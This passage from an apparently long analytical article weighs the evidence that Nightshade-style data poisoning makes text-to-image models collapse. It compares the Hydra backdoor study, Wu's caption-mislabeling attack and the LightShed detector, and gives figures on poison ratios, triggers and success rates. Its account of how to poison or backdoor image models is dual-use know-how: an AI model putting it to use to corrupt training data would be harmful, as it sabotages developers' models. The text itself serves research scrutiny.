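Both collapse papers passed peer review at major security conferences in 2024, Nightshade at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the follow-up at ACM CCS. Reviewers judge whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow, but they rarely retrain the models. They also can't detect a bug in the training code or an unlucky choice of concepts. Several inconsistencies remained after review, such as the two different counts of clean samples for SDXL.

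Anyone can make perturbed images with the free Nightshade tool, but to repeat the collapse experiments, a researcher would also need the lists of concepts and destinations, the clean data and the training settings. In January 2024, Zhao told VentureBeat that the group would probably release an open-source version of Nightshade at some point. In May 2025, the group posted code for *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, but it covers the captioning attack, not the collapse.

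Confirmation would be more convincing if another group saw the collapse using its own concepts, clean data and quality measures than if it reran the original code. A rerun would mainly show whether the same procedure gives the same numbers.

### Citations that are not replications

*Awakening the Hydra* credits "recent studies" with identifying implosion and cites three works, but only one of them, the paper by Ding's group, is about poisoning many concepts. The citations therefore don't show that three groups have seen implosion. Another of the three is a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues on matching words with objects, which appeared three years before Nightshade. Ding's group adapted its alignment-difficulty score from that paper.

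The third is a 2024 *Nature* study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on model collapse, a separate problem in which models degrade when trained on AI-generated data.

Other papers use parts of the Nightshade work but don't test the collapse. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), for example, describes an attack that puts logos into pictures. It applies the Nightshade observation that few training images concern any one concept.

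### What happened to older attacks at scale

Wang's group studied backdoors, which are false associations that take effect only when a prompt contains a trigger, usually a rare word. In one of their examples, "a photo of sunglass" should still produce sunglasses, but the same prompt with the trigger should produce a sandwich. Nightshade as published has no trigger and changes what the ordinary word produces.

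The group simulated a model that eight attackers modify in turn, as can happen when users download a free model, change it and share it again. Each attacker added a share of up to 500 source-destination pairs to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The group compared its own method, Hydra, with five older ones, including a version of Nightshade. The table shows how often human raters judged that pictures made without a trigger matched their prompts, which were based on LAION. The unmodified model scored 100% and had an FID of 18.7.

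| Method | 50 pairs | 150 pairs | 250 pairs | 500 pairs | FID at 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 60.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% | 22.4% | 80.9 |
| Rickroll | 91.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% | 22.5 |
| Bagm | 75.0% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 58.3% | 21.6 |
| Villan | 35.8% | 29.6% | 34.5% | 29.7% | 23.2 |
| Nightshade | 83.2% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 21.6 |
| Hydra | 98.3% | 98.6% | 97.9% | 96.6% | 20.1 |

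The Nightshade version lost 17 percentage points with 50 pairs and 41 with 500. On MSCOCO and ImageNet, it ended at 58%. The raters judged only 100 pictures per model, so small differences could be sampling error, but a fall from 83% to 59% is too large for that. This is the best outside evidence that damage grows with the number of attacked concepts.

This study is weaker evidence for general collapse, because the group apparently averaged accuracy over the attacked concepts, prompted without their triggers. A wrong picture for "sunglass" could therefore mean only that an attack on "sunglass" with a trigger had also affected the word without the trigger. The group reported no separate score for words that none of the attackers used.

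The pictures also stayed fairly good. With 500 pairs, the Nightshade version had an FID of 21.6, not far above the clean model's 18.7, and its average aesthetics score fell only from 5.1 to 4.7. In the Chicago group's test, SDXL's FID more than tripled with the same number of poisoned concepts. Wang's attacks still succeeded 87% of the time when the prompt included the trigger, whereas most of the individual attacks in Ding's collapsed models seem to have failed.

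EvilEdit came closest to a collapse. It directly rewrites cross-attention matrices, so its failure supports the idea that many changes to a shared matrix interfere with one another. But EvilEdit uses no training data, so its failure doesn't confirm that data poisoning has the same effect.

EvilEdit's FID also casts doubt on the Chicago group's score of 49.4 for pure noise. Raters still accepted 22% of EvilEdit's pictures with 500 pairs, yet its FID was 80.9. The two studies may have used different reference images, but noise should not score so much better than a model that can still draw some prompts correctly.

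The attack method made more difference than the number of concepts. With 50 pairs, accuracy ranged from 36% to 98% across methods, while no method lost more than 38 points between 50 and 500 pairs. Rickroll, which changes the text encoder but not the image generator, lost almost nothing between 50 and 250 pairs. Raters found that Villan's triggers never worked, but its accuracy on prompts without triggers was already down to 36% with 50 pairs. Successful false associations can't explain that loss, so the training itself must have damaged the model.

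### Doubts about the Nightshade comparison

Some of the published figures suggest an error or an unfaithful version of Nightshade. With 50 pairs on MSCOCO, the Nightshade version has an attack success rate of 76.1% as judged by humans and 75.8% as judged by CLIP, and a clean accuracy of 74.0% by humans and 41.7% by CLIP. The paper gives the same four figures elsewhere for ordinary further training with a random trigger word, supposedly on LAION.

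Someone may have copied the numbers into the wrong table. Or the "Nightshade" in this comparison may have been little more than ordinary training on mismatched pairs with a trigger added. In that case, the results would be weak evidence about Nightshade's perturbed images, but would still show what happens when false associations accumulate.

The group's CLIP results also don't fit its pass mark. It set the mark at the 25th percentile of scores for clean pictures, so about 75% of such pictures should pass, but it reports 95.9% for the clean model on LAION. This may be because the reference pictures came from other prompts. For the Nightshade version on MSCOCO with 50 pairs, human raters accepted 74% of pictures, but only 42% passed the CLIP test. An automatic test can therefore make a model look much worse than it does to people, which is a reason for caution about the Chicago follow-up,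 where no human raters scored the collapsed models.

### Five hundred false associations in a working model

Hydra largely avoided the decline. With 500 pairs from eight attackers, 97.5% of pictures made with a trigger showed the attacker's chosen concept, and 96.6% of those made without one matched the prompt. On MSCOCO, accuracy without a trigger was 90.8%. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.5% with 50 pairs to 91.6% with 500. The paper does not explain the increase.

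The group also attacked one model with six different methods in turn, dividing 50 pairs among them. When Hydra was used first, its accuracy without triggers fell from 98.3% to 91.3% after the other five attacks. This setup represents uncoordinated attackers more realistically, but each method had only eight or nine pairs, and the group tested only the prompts from the first attack.

These results do not show that a model could keep working after 500 Nightshade attacks. With a trigger, "sunglass" can keep its normal meaning while the trigger and "sunglass" together get a new one, so the model is in effect learning 500 new expressions. Nightshade instead gives the ordinary word a false meaning, which conflicts with every clean picture of sunglasses in the training data. Wang's attackers also control the whole training process, whereas an artist who posts perturbed images controls neither the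 other data nor how a developer trains on it.

But the results are evidence that an image model can hold hundreds of false associations and still function. They also fit poorly with the theory Ding's group proposed. A picture of a sandwich captioned "sunglass" would probably count as a mismatch in the alignment-difficulty score, even with an unfamiliar trigger word in the caption. Enough such pairs would raise the score, yet this model kept working.

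Wang's group didn't calculate the score, so its value is unknown. The result fits better with the group's explanation, that models deteriorate when training signals conflict, than with the idea that a model can hold only a fixed number of false associations.

### Tests on transformer-based generators

The Stable Diffusion models in the Chicago collapse experiments all use U-Nets. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, both from 2024, use transformers and add a language model called T5 to their CLIP text encoders. Attacks on a few concepts work on these newer models, but no one seems to have published a test of ordinary poisoning with hundreds of concepts on them.

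Wu and colleagues came closest to confirming the collapse on FLUX. Their method makes tiny changes to a picture so that the developer's own captioning software mislabels it, for example by describing a photo of a statue as a cat. The picture and its wrong caption then form a poison sample. They trained three existing models further on 12,500 pairs, 25% of which were poisoned, with 125 poison samples for each of 25 concepts.

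| Model | Attack success with tricked captions | Attack success with manually changed captions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

A transformer doesn't protect a model from poisoning. The success rate would also count noise as a success, but Wu and colleagues observed that the poisoned SDXL often drew the destination concept clearly. Its output did not turn into noise, at least on the targeted prompts, even though a quarter of its training pairs were false.

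Wu's result is relevant to whether the number of concepts or the amount of poison causes the collapse. Ding's group used a slightly lower share of poison, 20%, spread over 250 concepts, and only 46% of SDXL's pictures then passed the group's tests. The comparison is only weak evidence that the number of concepts is the cause, because Wu's training set was smaller, with about 3,100 poison samples compared with Ding's 10,000, and success on 25 targets doesn't show what happened to other prompts.

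Wang's group tested Hydra on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 96.1% of pictures without a trigger matched their prompts. That test apparently used only 50 pairs, because the scores beside it for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are identical to the earlier 50-pair results. The group reports no results for the older methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the test can't show whether a less careful attack would ruin the model.

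The effect of many attacks on these newer models is hard to predict. Language-model embeddings tend to overlap more than CLIP's, so, according to the shared-matrix calculation, both the damage and the repair by clean data should spread more widely.

Recent generators also go through training stages that the collapse experiments left out. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image models and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had been tuned on human preferences. This tuning weakened a single attack in their own test. It might also repair some general damage, or it might make the pictures look better without restoring the right subjects.

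### Has a deployed model suffered?

There seems to be no public report of a deployed image model that collapsed, or became visibly worse, because of Nightshade, but many people have downloaded the tool. VentureBeat reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days after its release in January 2024. By mid-2025, Nightshade and Glaze, the same group's tool for protecting an artist's style, had more than 8.8 million downloads between them, according to the project page for LightShed, a method for defeating both. Glaze already had 2.2 million when Nightshade came out, so the combined figure is weak evidence of how often people downloaded Nightshade.

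Download counts also don't measure how many perturbed images people posted or how many ended up in a training set. At the Chicago group's ratio of poison to clean data, a 500-concept attack on a full-size dataset would take about ten million poison samples, or an average of 40 for each of the first 250,000 downloads. The images would also have to cover the same few hundred concepts, and people would have to perturb all images of any one concept toward the same other concept.

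Developers have said very little. Zhao told VentureBeat that he had not heard from the companies behind the main image generators and did not expect to. MIT Technology Review later asked the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for comment, and only OpenAI replied. It said that it was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse", as 80 Level reported in *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*. 80 Level took the word "abuse" as a sign that the tools work, but a company could object to an attack that had never harmed it, and OpenAI did not discuss data poisoning directly.

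Several ordinary safeguards could limit the effect of Nightshade images, and the most direct is to find and clean them. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the perturbation. At that rate, about 2,000 of ten million perturbed images would escape detection, or four for each of 500 concepts. The general-purpose filters that the Chicago group tested let through about half of the Nightshade images.

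LightShed learns what the perturbations look like from publicly available examples, according to the University of Cambridge, so a new version of Nightshade might evade LightShed until someone retrains it. LightShed's creators presented the work in August 2025 and share the code only for research, but a large developer could build a similar detector. It is not known whether any developer uses one.

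Changes in how developers prepare data would also limit the damage. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image models and found that every model since DALL-E 3 with documented training data used machine-written captions, which make ordinary mismatched pairs ineffective. Nightshade's images get past the captioning software, but Wu and colleagues expect perturbations made for one model to have little effect on others, and artists can't tailor their images to a commercial model whose image encoder is secret. The newer captioning attack is designed to overcome both obstacles, and it fooled commercial services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time in the group's tests.

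The absence of a visible collapse in commercial models is weak evidence against the laboratory result. If almost no working poison reaches a commercial model, it should behave normally whether or not the claim about collapse is correct. Even if a model did collapse, the public might not see it, because a developer who tests a model before release would notice the nonsensical images and go back to an earlier version.

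If a newly released model performed poorly, that would not confirm the collapse, because a bug or poor training data could also make a model worse. A developer could provide much better evidence by training two copies of a current model, one with a known number of Nightshade images and the other with clean images in their place. The developer could then publish the results for prompts far in meaning from every poisoned concept.
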